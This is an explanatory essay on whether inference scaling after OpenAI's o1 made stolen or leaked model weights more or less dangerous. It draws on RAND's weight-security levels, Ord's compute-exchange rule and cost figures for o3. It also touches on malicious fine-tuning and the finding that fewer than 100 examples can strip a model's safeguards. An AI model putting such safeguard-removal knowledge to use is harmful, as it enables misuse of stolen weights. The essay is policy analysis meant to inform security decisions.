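# Did Inference Scaling Make Stolen or Leaked AI Model Weights More or Less Dangerous?

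## Model weights, inference compute and what changed with o1

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, uses its weights in a long calculation that turns input text into a prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one). During training, the developer adjusts the weights until the predictions are good. After that, the weights stay fixed and are stored in a file, which takes up terabytes for the largest models. Weight security means protecting this file from theft and leaks.

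After September 2024, when the American company OpenAI announced a model called o1, writers disagreed about how much those measures matter. The model did markedly better on hard problems when it had more computing power during use. Some writers concluded that stolen weights had become less dangerous, since a thief would still have to pay for that computing power for each task. Others thought the weights had become more dangerous because extra computing power could bring out new abilities in an existing model.

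### What the holder of a file can do

A developer that keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Someone who has the weights can run the model without these controls. A 2024 report on securing model weights, by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, listed only two other things that such a person needs. These are inference compute, which is the computing power used to run a model rather than train it, and the architecture, which is the layout of the calculation into which the weights fit. The architecture is a small piece of information that many employees know, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights, so in practice the requirement is chips.

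Theft puts the weights in the hands of one actor, perhaps an intelligence service or a rival company, which has good reason not to share them. A leak makes them available to anyone and can't be undone. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose, are in the same position as leaked ones. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly; the press reports it cited concerned a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. The difference between theft and leaks matters because a leak reaches thousands of people who own very little hardware, while a state that steals a model may own data centres.

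### The view before o1

RAND's spring 2024 report is a good statement of the older view that weights deserve more protection than the other parts of an AI system because they hold the results of all the expensive work. To produce them, a developer has to assemble data, develop algorithms and run thousands of processors for months. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that using a trained model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output, so a thief with modest aims could treat the running cost as zero and gain nearly the whole value of the training run.

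Other language models, like GPT-4, take far more compute to train than to run once. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI found that for language models released since 2012, the compute for a single inference (one pass through the model) is usually close to the square root of the training compute. They measured both in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. A model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would need about 10¹² to run once, so its training compute would be enough for a trillion runs.

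Because theft matters more as models become more capable, RAND proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 most opportunistic attacks by professionals, and SL3 criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. SL5, the highest level, should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against such operations, and that the necessary measures might take around five years to develop.

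RAND's half-cent figure was a price per token, which was a fair guide to the cost of misuse as long as a model's best answer to a question was short.

### Spending more at the moment of use

A model generates text one token at a time, and each token takes computing power. Using more compute on a task therefore means having the model generate more text, and there are two ways to do that.

One way to use more inference compute is to have the model make a single long attempt, writing out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it commits to an answer. People in the field loosely call this "thinking". Older models could do it when asked, but OpenAI trained o1 to do it through reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever leads to correct results. Through this training, the model learned to catch its own mistakes and drop approaches that were failing. Models of this kind are called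 reasoning models.

The other way is to make many attempts in parallel and keep the best. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) tested this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems from software projects. An openly available model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, solved 15.9% of them with one attempt per problem. With 250 attempts per problem, it produced at least one correct solution for 56% of them. Using this gain requires identifying the correct attempt, which automatic tests can do for code. Where no such check exists, one has to take the most common answer or have another model score the attempts, and in the same experiments both methods stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

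Inference scaling means getting better answers by using more inference compute per task. The idea predates 2024, but o1 drew much more attention to it. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024), which announced o1, charted the model's accuracy on the AIME, a fifteen-question qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Accuracy rose with the compute spent on reinforcement learning in one chart and with "test-time compute", another name for inference compute, in the other. Both compute axes were logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplied the compute by the same factor. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, described the pattern as accuracy rising linearly while compute grows exponentially.

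OpenAI's first o1 results already showed that the benefit of extra inference depended heavily on the kind of task. On the AIME, OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-4o, had solved 12% of the problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 parallel attempts, and 93% with a learned scoring function choosing among 1,000. The thousandfold increase in attempts added 19 points, compared with the 62 gained by switching to the new model. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, a vote among 64 attempts raised the score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and the biology score fell by a point. The gain was much larger in programming. A version of o1 with further training in coding scored 213 points on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics when limited to 50 submissions per problem, and 362, above the gold-medal line, when allowed 10,000.

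OpenAI gave a dramatic demonstration of inference scaling on 20 December 2024, when it previewed its next reasoning model, o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported two runs on 100 unpublished puzzles from its ARC-AGI benchmark. o3 scored 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times the compute. GPT-4o had scored 5%. The reported token counts imply about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both runs, or 57 million per puzzle in the larger one.

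The best-remembered estimate of what o3 cost to run on ARC-AGI was about $3,000 a puzzle. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that the cheaper setting had cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles. The more expensive setting used 172 times as much compute, which works out to a little under $2,900 a puzzle. In March 2025 ARC Prize recalculated with the prices of a costlier OpenAI model, and the new estimate was possibly $30,000, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. ARC Prize's table now gives $4,560. All of these figures are token counts multiplied by list prices, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what the run cost. The factor of 172 is more reliable. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

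ARC Prize added that nobody could have got these results by giving GPT-4 more compute. The o3 preview had been trained to use long reasoning and, as OpenAI disclosed, had also been trained on three quarters of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles. How much extra inference compute helps depends on the weights, so a thief would need both the compute and weights that can make use of it.

### A rule of thumb for the exchange

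If compute at the moment of use can stand in for compute in training, the natural next step is to ask at what rate. People on both sides of the dispute reach for the same formula. Toby Ord, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, set it down in February 2025 in an essay for the research group Forethought, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025):

Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

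An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and pre-training is the main phase of training, in which the model learns to predict text. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP gets 10,000 times the usual inference compute on a task, it should perform that task about as well as a model trained with 10²⁶·⁸ FLOP, roughly 630 times as much. This is because the formula converts four orders of magnitude of inference compute into 2.8 of training compute.

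The 0.7 is a compromise between two earlier pieces of work. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 small networks to play the board game Hex with the AlphaZero method, in which a network guides a search through possible moves, and then varied how far each could search during play. With ten times as much training compute, a player could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, which gives a coefficient of about 0.85. Jones had thought of compute during play as much cheaper than training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. On reflection, he thought the key difference was that search during play has to solve only the current position, whereas training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet.

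*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) extended the Hex result and compared several other techniques, most of them for language models. The estimates differ by type of task. The last column is calculated by division.

| Type of task | Extra inference compute (orders of magnitude) | Training compute saved (orders of magnitude) | Implied coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
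| Most language tasks that need no specific facts or very concrete skills | 1–2 | about 1 | 0.5–1 |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning, or that split into easier parts | 2–3 | about 2 | 0.7–1 |
| Tasks with cheaply checked answers and many parallel attempts (code, formal proofs) | 5–6 | 3–4 | 0.5–0.8 |

The rate of exchange is much the same in every row, but the rows differ in how far the exchange can go before it stops. The formula's great weakness is that it doesn't show where that point is. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a later version of the essay, warned that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude and that getting past such a plateau takes substantial research and engineering. The plateaus do move, and Ord pointed out that o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the smallest of OpenAI's reasoning models. But someone who takes an older model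 and multiplies its inference compute by 100,000 should not expect the 3.5 orders of magnitude that the formula gives.

The rule predates most reasoning models, but a more recent check suggests that it still holds fairly well. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared the scores of current models grouped by training compute. On GPQA, models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that the larger models reached with 111,300. He put the gap at 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would give a coefficient of about 0.7, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders, which gives about 0.85. Both values fall within the older range. He also found that scores levelled off with more tokens in every half-year of releases he examined, although the number of tokens that models could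 use before that point has generally grown.

### Where the extra compute goes

The extra compute discussed so far is used to answer a user's question. Ord calls this inference-at-deployment. He distinguishes it from inference-during-training, in which the developer runs a model extensively to produce data, such as worked solutions to hard problems, and trains the next model on them. OpenAI reportedly made o3 partly in this way, using many runs of o1. The distinction makes a large financial difference to a thief, who must pay for inference-at-deployment on every task but gets the benefit of inference-during-training with the stolen weights, because the developer has already paid for it.

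Ord's discussion of weight theft covers both sides of the argument. Suppose that training compute stays constant while inference compute at deployment grows a hundredfold. Stealing the weights then saves little for a thief who wants to run the model at the scale of a commercial service, because running it costs far more than training it would have. But a thief who wants good answers to a few questions, such as how to obtain a biological weapon, can afford to spend heavily on each one, and more models than before will be good enough for the purpose. The dispute is over which effect is larger, and whether the answer is the same for a state with its own data centres as for a small group with one dangerous task in mind.

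## The case that stolen weights became less dangerous

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the results of training but not the compute needed to run the model. When much of a model's ability comes from the compute used for each answer, the weights alone provide less of that ability, and the thief has to supply the compute. Ord drew this conclusion in a February 2025 Forethought essay. He expected a shift to inference-at-deployment to have eight effects, one of which was to make securing model weights less valuable.

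### Ord's argument

Ord started by supposing that, for some years, almost all growth in compute would go into answering questions, while the pre-trained models underneath would stay at about the level of GPT-4 or improve only slowly. He had some reason to take this seriously. Compute for pre-training had grown about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, but late in 2024 unnamed employees of the leading companies told reporters that attempts to go well beyond GPT-4 had brought only modest gains. Three weeks before the governance essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) had noted that no models much larger than GPT-4 had appeared.

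Suppose training compute levels off and the compute used for inference at deployment grows a hundredfold. In a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord compared pre-training to putting an employee through school and university, and inference to letting that employee spend more hours on the job. A thief who takes the weights avoids paying for the training but still has to pay for inference, and each task now needs a hundred times as much of it.

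Stealing a GPT-4-level model saves the thief the cost of training one, and that cost keeps falling. Ord put the decline at about a factor of four a year, through better algorithms and chips. From the $78 million that RAND cited for GPT-4, the saving would fall to about $20 million after one year, $5 million after two and a little over $1 million after three. Under the older pattern, each new frontier model cost far more to train than the last, so stealing the newest one became more valuable. With training compute stuck at one level, next year's frontier model is worth no more to a thief than this year's, and training an equivalent model costs less.

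The cost of running a stolen model has risen a hundredfold, and at commercial scale it now far exceeds the cost of the training run that the thief avoided.

The interview adds that if pre-trained models really do stop improving at some level, somebody will eventually publish an open-weight model at that level, and no better one will follow. A thief would then be stealing something close to what anyone can download. Ord allowed that the newest weights would keep some advantage, because a model becomes incoherent when its chain of thought gets ten times longer unless its developer has used a lot of reinforcement learning to prevent this. The weights contain the results of that training, so a thief gets them without having to do the training. In the essay, he assumed that this training was a fairly small, one-off cost.

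By October 2025, Ord claimed only that inference scaling would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights, and he had raised his assumed plateau to the level of GPT-5.

### The cost equation

An appendix to the Forethought essay makes it possible to put numbers on the argument. Ord counted the cost of an AI system as all the compute it uses over its lifetime: pre-training, post-training (the further training that follows pre-training, including the reinforcement learning that produces a reasoning model) and deployment. He approximated the total as

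C ≈ ND + C_post-training + dNI

The symbols have these meanings:

- C is the total compute over the system's lifetime, in FLOP.
- N is the number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- C_post-training is the compute for post-training.
- d is the number of times anyone uses the model, for example the number of questions people ask it.
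- I is the number of inference steps per use, for example the number of tokens in an answer, including the chain of thought.

Both products follow from the fact that processing one token uses each parameter about once, and so takes roughly N operations. Pre-training processes D tokens, which takes about ND operations. Answering d questions at I tokens each means generating dI tokens, which takes about dNI operations. Ord left out the constant in front of each term, so the results are only rough magnitudes.

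For a model of GPT-4's class, Ord used N = 10¹², D = 10¹³ and I = 10³. Pre-training then takes 10²⁵ FLOP and a single answer takes 10¹⁵, so deployment uses as much compute as pre-training after 10¹⁰ answers. N appears in both terms and cancels out, so deployment overtakes pre-training once the model has written more tokens than it read in training. Ten billion answers is a lot for one organisation, but a commercial service with a million users would reach that number in a year if each user asked 27 questions a day. Ord noted that commercial frontier systems apparently tend to use more compute in deployment than in training.

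Ord did not calculate how much compute a thief would save. A thief avoids the compute for pre-training (ND) and post-training (C_post-training) but still needs the compute for deployment (dNI). If post-training is small, as Ord assumed, theft saves ND / (ND + dNI) of the lifetime compute, which simplifies to D / (D + dI). With 10¹⁰ questions and 1,000 tokens per answer, theft saves half of the total. If each answer takes 100,000 tokens instead, deployment takes 10¹⁰ × 10¹² × 10⁵ = 10²⁷ FLOP, pre-training still takes 10²⁵, and theft saves about 1%.

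| Questions the thief asks | Share of total compute saved, 1,000 tokens per answer | Share saved, 100,000 tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 99% | 50% |
| 10¹⁰ | 50% | 1% |
| 10¹² | 1% | 0.01% |

If a FLOP cost the same in training and inference, and the training run cost $78 million, the thief in the middle row would save that $78 million but have to spend $7.8 billion on inference.

Holding the model's ability fixed makes the case stronger. By the 0.7 rule of thumb, a hundredfold increase in inference is equivalent to about 25 times as much pre-training compute. Suppose the developer had reached the same ability through pre-training. The standard compute-efficient method is to raise parameters and data by the same factor, so each goes up about fivefold, and answers stay at 1,000 tokens. Pre-training then takes 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and answering 10¹⁰ questions takes 5 × 10²⁵, because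 the larger model needs more compute per token. Stealing this model saves the thief 83% of the total compute, compared with about 1% for the equally able model that relies on more inference. The thief would also need 20 times as much compute to answer the same questions with the second model.

The calculation makes the argument look stronger than it is, because it assumes that all ten billion questions get 100,000 tokens. That is a plausible length for a hard problem (o3 used about 56,000 tokens per attempt on ARC-AGI puzzles) but more than an ordinary one needs. Ord pointed out that a user can apply 1,000 times the normal amount of compute to a deep problem and nothing extra to an easy one, whereas a larger pre-trained model uses more compute on every question. If the thief gives 100,000 tokens to one question in a hundred and 1,000 to the others, the average is about 2,000, and theft saves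 a third of the total compute.

It also counts only compute, which, as Ord says, is not the only thing one might care about. A company choosing between stealing a model and training one can compare the costs. But the FLOP avoided are a poor measure of what a group gains if it has no engineers or training data and could not train a GPT-4-class model at any price.

### Open-weight models

Ord made the same argument about models whose developers give the weights away. When all the compute went into pre-training, people who download the model get the benefit of it for free. When the same ability depends on large amounts of inference, they have to pay to run that inference on their own chips every time. The second kind of open-weight model is therefore less attractive to users and does less to spread dangerous abilities. Ord concluded that open-weight models would matter less strategically, for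 good and for ill.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord called this "bring your own compute". His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that publishing the weights hands over almost everything if 99% of a system's total compute is spent in training, but is not especially generous if 99% is spent in use, because users must supply that compute themselves. Ord agreed and said the same applies to a legitimate user of open weights and a spy who has hacked in and stolen them.

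The parallel also covers leaked models, but it poses a problem for his view. Most open-weight users have ordinary work to do and care about the cost of each answer, whereas someone who wants help with one attack may care much less.

### Who could afford to run a stolen model

The equation applies to a thief who wants to run something like a commercial service. People who worry about stolen weights often have other thieves in mind, and a version of the argument that covers those thieves was circulating by January 2025, within weeks of the o3 preview.

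Under the older pattern, a terrorist group that obtained a frontier model to help prepare an attack would have had little left to pay for. If the model is at its best only with very large amounts of inference, the group also needs money or data-centre hardware to get much out of it, and most such groups have neither. At ARC Prize's figure of $4,560 a puzzle for o3's larger run, $1 million would buy about 220 answers of that kind. A thief would pay for chips and electricity rather than OpenAI's list prices, but the argument depends only on the rough size of the cost. A group that has to experiment, fail and ask again would use up 220 answers quickly. The argument is much weaker for a group that has only three good questions to ask.

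For states, several of which own data centres, the argument is about competition. When one state steals a model from a company in another, both sides have the same weights, so the advantage goes to whichever has more chips and power to run them. If the victim has ten times the chips, it can run ten times as many copies, or give each copy ten times the inference, which by the rule of thumb is worth a fivefold increase in training compute. Theft used to close most of the gap between a leader and a follower, but now the follower would still be held back by having less hardware.

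The number of copies matters too, because a state might want to use a very capable model as a large workforce. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run "millions" of copies of it. Ord's Forethought essay cites this figure and points out that if inference per task rises by a factor of 100, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks. On that arithmetic, a state that stole such a model and had a cluster of the same size to run it on would get the equivalent of tens of thousands of workers, whether it ran that many copies at full speed or millions at a hundredth of the speed.

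The competition argument is incomplete, because a state can lose the race for the best AI and still use a stolen model to break into power stations or design a weapon. A rival that outspends the thief protects its own lead, but it is less clear that this protects anyone else. The argument also assumes that the victim has more chips than the thief.

Expensive inference also reduces the number of actors who could run a frontier model at full strength, and so lowers the chance that one of them does something terrible. If a thousand groups can each cause a disaster, one reckless or mistaken group is enough, even if the other 999 hold back. Philosophers call a version of this problem the unilateralist's curse. This argument applies only to what thieves could do with the weights, because a model that relies on inference for its ability may come in a smaller file, which is easier to steal.

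Together, these points come close to showing that stolen weights are not a great danger, because a thief with little compute can't run the model and one with a lot doesn't need it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord said that an actor with a lot of compute might turn even a fairly small set of weights into something amazing, which would make proliferation worse, but that such an actor could have trained its own model. He said he wasn't sure, but judged that on the whole getting hold of the weights had become less important.

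The dilemma doesn't cover every case. Ord also points out that training works best with all the chips in one place, while inference is easy to spread over many sites. An organisation with several scattered data centres can therefore have the resources to run a stolen model but be unable to train one. The same can be true of an organisation with plenty of chips but few people who know how to train a frontier model. Some governments probably fit one of these descriptions, and how much they would gain from a theft depends on what they wanted to do with the model.

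### Misusers with small budgets

Anton Leicht reached a similar conclusion about misuse in general in *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, an essay published on 9 January 2025 in his AI politics newsletter, *Threading the Needle*. He called the shift to inference scaling "pretty good for preventing misuse in the short term". He observed that the usual misuse scenarios feature extortionists, terrorists and others with "limited resources and unlimited malicious intent". They would gladly use a cheap tool, such as an open-weight model on their own computer or a hosted model stripped of its safeguards, but they generally would not spend heavily on AI infrastructure. If the best results need a great deal of inference, they have to buy them from one of the few services with large enough clusters. Those services guard fairly well against abuse, are within reach of regulators and courts, and have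 a strong commercial interest in not helping criminals.

He was writing mainly about access to models, and the argument is somewhat weaker when applied to stolen weights. Someone who has the weights can bypass the developer and rent suitable chips from any cloud company, which may not know what its customer is running. They still need money for the chips, but the developer's safeguards no longer apply.

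Leicht's argument about countries applies better to stolen weights. Governments outside the United States and China had been able to assume that they could import models and run them at home. He argued that with inference scaling, permission to run a model locally is of little use to a country without the compute to get results from it. A country that stole the model would be no better off.

Leicht warned that the lower risk of misuse would be temporary. He thought it a foregone conclusion that costs would fall far enough for people to run such models outside the big clusters, and he did not expect legislatures to keep up when that happened. He worried that, in the meantime, opponents of regulation could cite the lower risk to win broad exemptions for open-weight models in laws meant to address risks several years away. He thought this a practical danger because a well-organised coalition,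 including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had already played a major part in defeating SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill.

The same facts could instead tempt governments to expand surveillance. If every first-rate answer has to come from a big cluster, watching the clusters is an effective way to watch everyone who uses AI. Leicht expected this to look attractive for as long as the relief lasted, and pointed out that governments rarely give up surveillance powers once they have them.

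### What the argument depends on

The case rests on three premises, and any one of them could fail without the others.

This argument requires training compute to level off and the extra inference to go into deployment rather than into training the next model. In the example where theft saves 1%, suppose that post-training also takes 10²⁷ FLOP instead of a negligible amount. The thief avoids that compute too, so the saving in the equation goes back up to half. Ord in effect granted this by limiting his claim to inference-at-deployment. The section "Whether the extra compute ends up in the weights" covers the evidence on what developers did.

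The argument also applies only to thieves who want to use the model at large scale. Ord's claim about costs covers thieves who would run it "at anything like the scale" of current leading models, and the table shows that the saving rises again as the number of questions falls. With 100,000 tokens per answer, a thief who asks 100 million questions saves half. Very few people who plan an attack need 100 million answers, so their saving depends on how many they do need and how long each one has to be. The section "How much thinking a dangerous task needs" covers this.

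Finally, the argument requires compute to stay scarce and expensive for the people one is worried about. Ord's essay and Leicht's diverge here. Ord notes that a GPT-4-level training run gets four times cheaper each year, which lowers the value of a stolen file, but better chips and algorithms also make models cheaper to run. If both costs fall at the same rate, theft saves the same share of a shrinking total, and more thieves can afford the rest. Wiblin suggested in the 80,000 Hours interview that running costs might fall by somewhat less than a factor of ten a year. At a full factor of ten, two years would cancel a hundredfold increase in inference. Ord expected prices to fall in steps, each letting new groups afford a given ability, but he doubted that this could continue indefinitely and thought that costs might stall while still too high for most tasks. Nobody knows where that floor is.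 A thief can wait, since the stolen file will still work when the price has come down. The section "Whether thieves can get the compute, and for how long that stops them" gives the figures.

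## The case that stolen weights became more dangerous

Waiting also helps a thief because researchers keep finding better ways to use existing models. Someone who stole a model's weights in 2024 can apply two more years of published techniques to the same weights in 2026. People who think inference scaling made stolen weights more dangerous argue that models that seem harmless can later be trained to reason, that extra inference makes more models capable enough to be dangerous, and that models that get their ability from inference have smaller files.

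The general worry is older than o1. Kembery (2024) observed in a July 2024 Cambridge dissertation, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, that most plans for controlling AI assumed huge, expensive models that few organisations could build and none could hide. He expected models to become smaller, easier to improve after release and more often open, though he acknowledged that unknown limits might stop the trend. The release of o1 two months later showed a specific way the trend could happen.

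### Weights that can learn to reason later

The argument about later training began to circulate online in September 2024, soon after OpenAI announced o1. The best open-weight models of the time, such as Meta's Llama 3 405B, were roughly as good as GPT-4 and didn't seem capable of the sustained thinking that would make them dangerous. But o1 showed that a model of about that class could learn to produce long, useful chains of reasoning with the right further training. The open models might therefore only have lacked a stage of training that somebody could add later.

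How soon others could copy o1-style reasoning depended on how much human labour it required, which outsiders didn't know. If it needed large sets of human-labelled examples, copying it would be slow. But the next generation of chatbots might be good enough to do the labelling, and then anyone with a moderate amount of compute could add o1-style reasoning to weights that were already public.

The danger in this account is a capability overhang, meaning ability that a model could show with better use but that nobody has yet drawn out. Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model with perhaps 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the scale expected for 2025. Outside evaluators find nothing alarming, but they test it without reasoning training because nobody outside the leading companies knows how to provide it. The developer publishes the weights. A few months later the method becomes cheap, someone applies it,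 and the model passes the level of ability that would have stopped the release. Evaluators miss more as pre-training grows, because there is more ability in the weights to draw out, and less as they learn the new techniques.

Another participant in the same discussion described how inference scaling could make matters worse. Someone could take an open-weight model, add reasoning training, and run it on research into improving similar models until the money ran out. Any resulting improvement would apply to all related open-weight models. He conceded that the process would have a limit, because most people would lack the compute to pre-train a next generation, but he still found it frightening.

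The reasoning method became public sooner than many people expected. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a reasoning model, R1, and described how it had trained it. The model attempted problems with known answers, and training rewarded the correct attempts. DeepSeek then retrained several small existing models on about 800,000 samples generated with R1, probably one to ten billion tokens, which is less than 0.1% of a usual pre-training set. One of them, with only 7 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on several hard mathematics benchmarks. One researcher described the implication as "proliferation by default". Many proposals for governing AI assume that the need for compute will keep advanced systems in a few hands, but ordinary hardware could run this small model with strong mathematical reasoning.

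R1 is good evidence for the mechanism, because DeepSeek used very little data to improve weights that other companies had already released. It is weaker evidence that the same method would make weights dangerous, because guess and check needs problems with checkable answers, and skill at competition mathematics may not carry over to planning an attack. The lag that people feared in 2024 was also short. Meta released Llama 4, which they had named as the likely example, in April 2025, after DeepSeek had already explained its method publicly, so evaluators had access to it too.

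All of this concerned weights that a developer publishes on purpose. The reasoning also applies to stolen weights, because a developer that keeps its weights private uses test results to decide how heavily to guard them. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, counts access controls on weights among the measures that depend on a model's measured abilities. If the tests miss abilities the model could gain later, the developer will guard the weights too lightly.

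Once weights are stolen, nobody can roll back every copy. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), makes the same point about public downloads, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says open-weight models have "no undo button". Researchers can at least study a published model and watch what people make of it, while a thief works in private and the developer may not know about the theft.

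Some guidance on open-weight models has since taken the overhang into account. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) lists it among the main risks of releasing weights, along with fine-tuning on dangerous material (further training on a small, specialised dataset). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging such a model by the most that a well-resourced outsider could get out of it. A company that sells access can judge its model as customers use it, with refusals and monitoring in place, so an open-weight model should count as reaching the same misuse threshold at a lower measured ability. A thief also runs the model without those protections, which suggests that developers should set security for private weights by the same worst-case measure.

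OpenAI has tried to show that this measurement is possible, and its attempt is the best reply to the overhang argument. Before releasing two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, its researchers acted as attackers and trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), this malicious fine-tuning improved the model, especially in biology, but on average left it below OpenAI's o3. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI concluded that even with its own training tools, the model stayed below "High", the level in its safety framework that calls for stronger safeguards. If a developer with better tools than any thief can't make the weights dangerous, the overhang is probably small at the time of the test.

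The test can't include techniques that nobody has invented yet. The most careful outside tester could not have used R1's recipe in September 2024. OpenAI's researchers thought that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace. A stolen frontier model also starts much closer to the dangerous level than gpt-oss did.

Reasoning training builds on what pre-training put into the weights, so filtering the pre-training data may limit the danger more lastingly. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, reports that outsiders can undo many protections by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples, whereas removing harmful topics from the pre-training data seems to hold up better. A thief would have to find the missing knowledge elsewhere. This protects only models whose developers filtered the data beforehand.

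### More models over the line

The threshold argument needs only existing techniques, whereas the overhang argument concerns ones that don't exist yet. If more inference improves a model's performance, a model that fails at a dangerous task at ordinary cost may succeed at high cost, so more models become worth stealing.

Ord himself raised this possibility and softened his conclusion. His February 2025 essay for Forethought described someone multiplying inference by 100,000 for a small number of important tasks, but he treated it as a problem for laws that regulate models by their training compute. His paragraph on weight theft didn't mention it, and the heading referred to "reducing" the value of securing weights. In the revised version, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI in October 2025, he added to that paragraph that more models are now good enough for a thief who has only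 a few questions to ask, and he changed the heading to "somewhat reducing". He made a parallel change for open-weight models. In February he expected them to become "much less valuable" and less dangerous, and in October he added that some misuse risks could rise. He didn't quantify either effect, so "somewhat" is a judgement that the benefit to society from higher running costs outweighs the extra misuse.

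The 0.7 rule of thumb implies that extra inference lowers the training compute a model needs to do a dangerous task. Suppose a task becomes feasible, with ordinary amounts of inference, for a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. (This number is invented, since nobody knows the real threshold.) A thief would then have to steal a model trained with at least that much compute. But with 1,000 times the usual inference, the task would also be feasible for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the European Union's AI Act starts to treat a model as a possible systemic risk. The rule converts those three extra orders of magnitude of inference into 2.1 orders of training compute, so the model would perform roughly as if it had been trained with 10²⁷·¹ FLOP.

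By the same rule, to catch up, a weaker model needs to multiply its inference by the gap in training compute raised to the power 1/0.7 (about 1.43). The table assumes that an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens and that a million tokens cost $10. That was OpenAI's price for GPT-4o output in December 2024, according to *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024).

| Training compute below the line by a factor of | Inference multiplier needed | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
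|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 27,000 | $0.27 |
| 100 | 720 | 720,000 | $7.20 |
| 1,000 | 19,300 | 19 million | $193 |

At $7.20 per question, 100 questions cost $720 and 10 billion cost $72 billion. The arguments that theft became less rewarding and that it became more dangerous both rest on this arithmetic, but with different numbers of questions.

This changes which weights need guarding. A security plan built around a company's newest flagship may leave last year's model on less protected machines, and a smaller company's model may never have had much protection. If either can do the dangerous task with a few hundred times as much inference, a thief has more targets, and some are easier to steal. Legal thresholds based on training compute can miss these models too. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view among researchers that such thresholds still work as a first screen but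 aren't enough on their own.

Goemans and colleagues call the effect "inference gain". They treat it as one of three ways to improve a system without changing its base model, along with better software around the model and access to special assets, such as classified data. They say inference gain can narrow the gap between the best models and the next tier. In one of their examples, a new way of combining many attempts let a model with only 4 billion parameters match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. In another, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several well-known tests while using only 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. However, two models that tie on a benchmark aren't necessarily equally useful to a criminal.

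Neither the table nor the formula behind it shows where extra inference stops helping. In the last row, a thief would need the model to make good use of 19 million tokens on one question. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, made this objection in a January 2025 comment on *Scaling inference*, a post by Ryan Kidd of the AI safety training programme MATS. He compared search at inference time to a stimulant drug, which raises the score at once but soon reaches its limit, after which one needs a smarter model. If searching harder were enough, he argued, computers would have solved chess in the 1960s, because even then they could examine more positions than a grandmaster does. On this view, the first row of the table is realistic, the second depends on the task and the third is mostly unrealistic.

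Goemans and colleagues address a version of this objection. Many well-known demonstrations of what better software can do with a model used models at or near the frontier, so the base model still seems to set the limit. One example is Google's Big Sleep, a system that found a previously unknown software flaw. They answer that the ceiling may stay where it is while the floor rises, allowing more people to do something dangerous. That seems right about the number of possible culprits, but it leaves open whether the models those people can get are capable enough for any given task.

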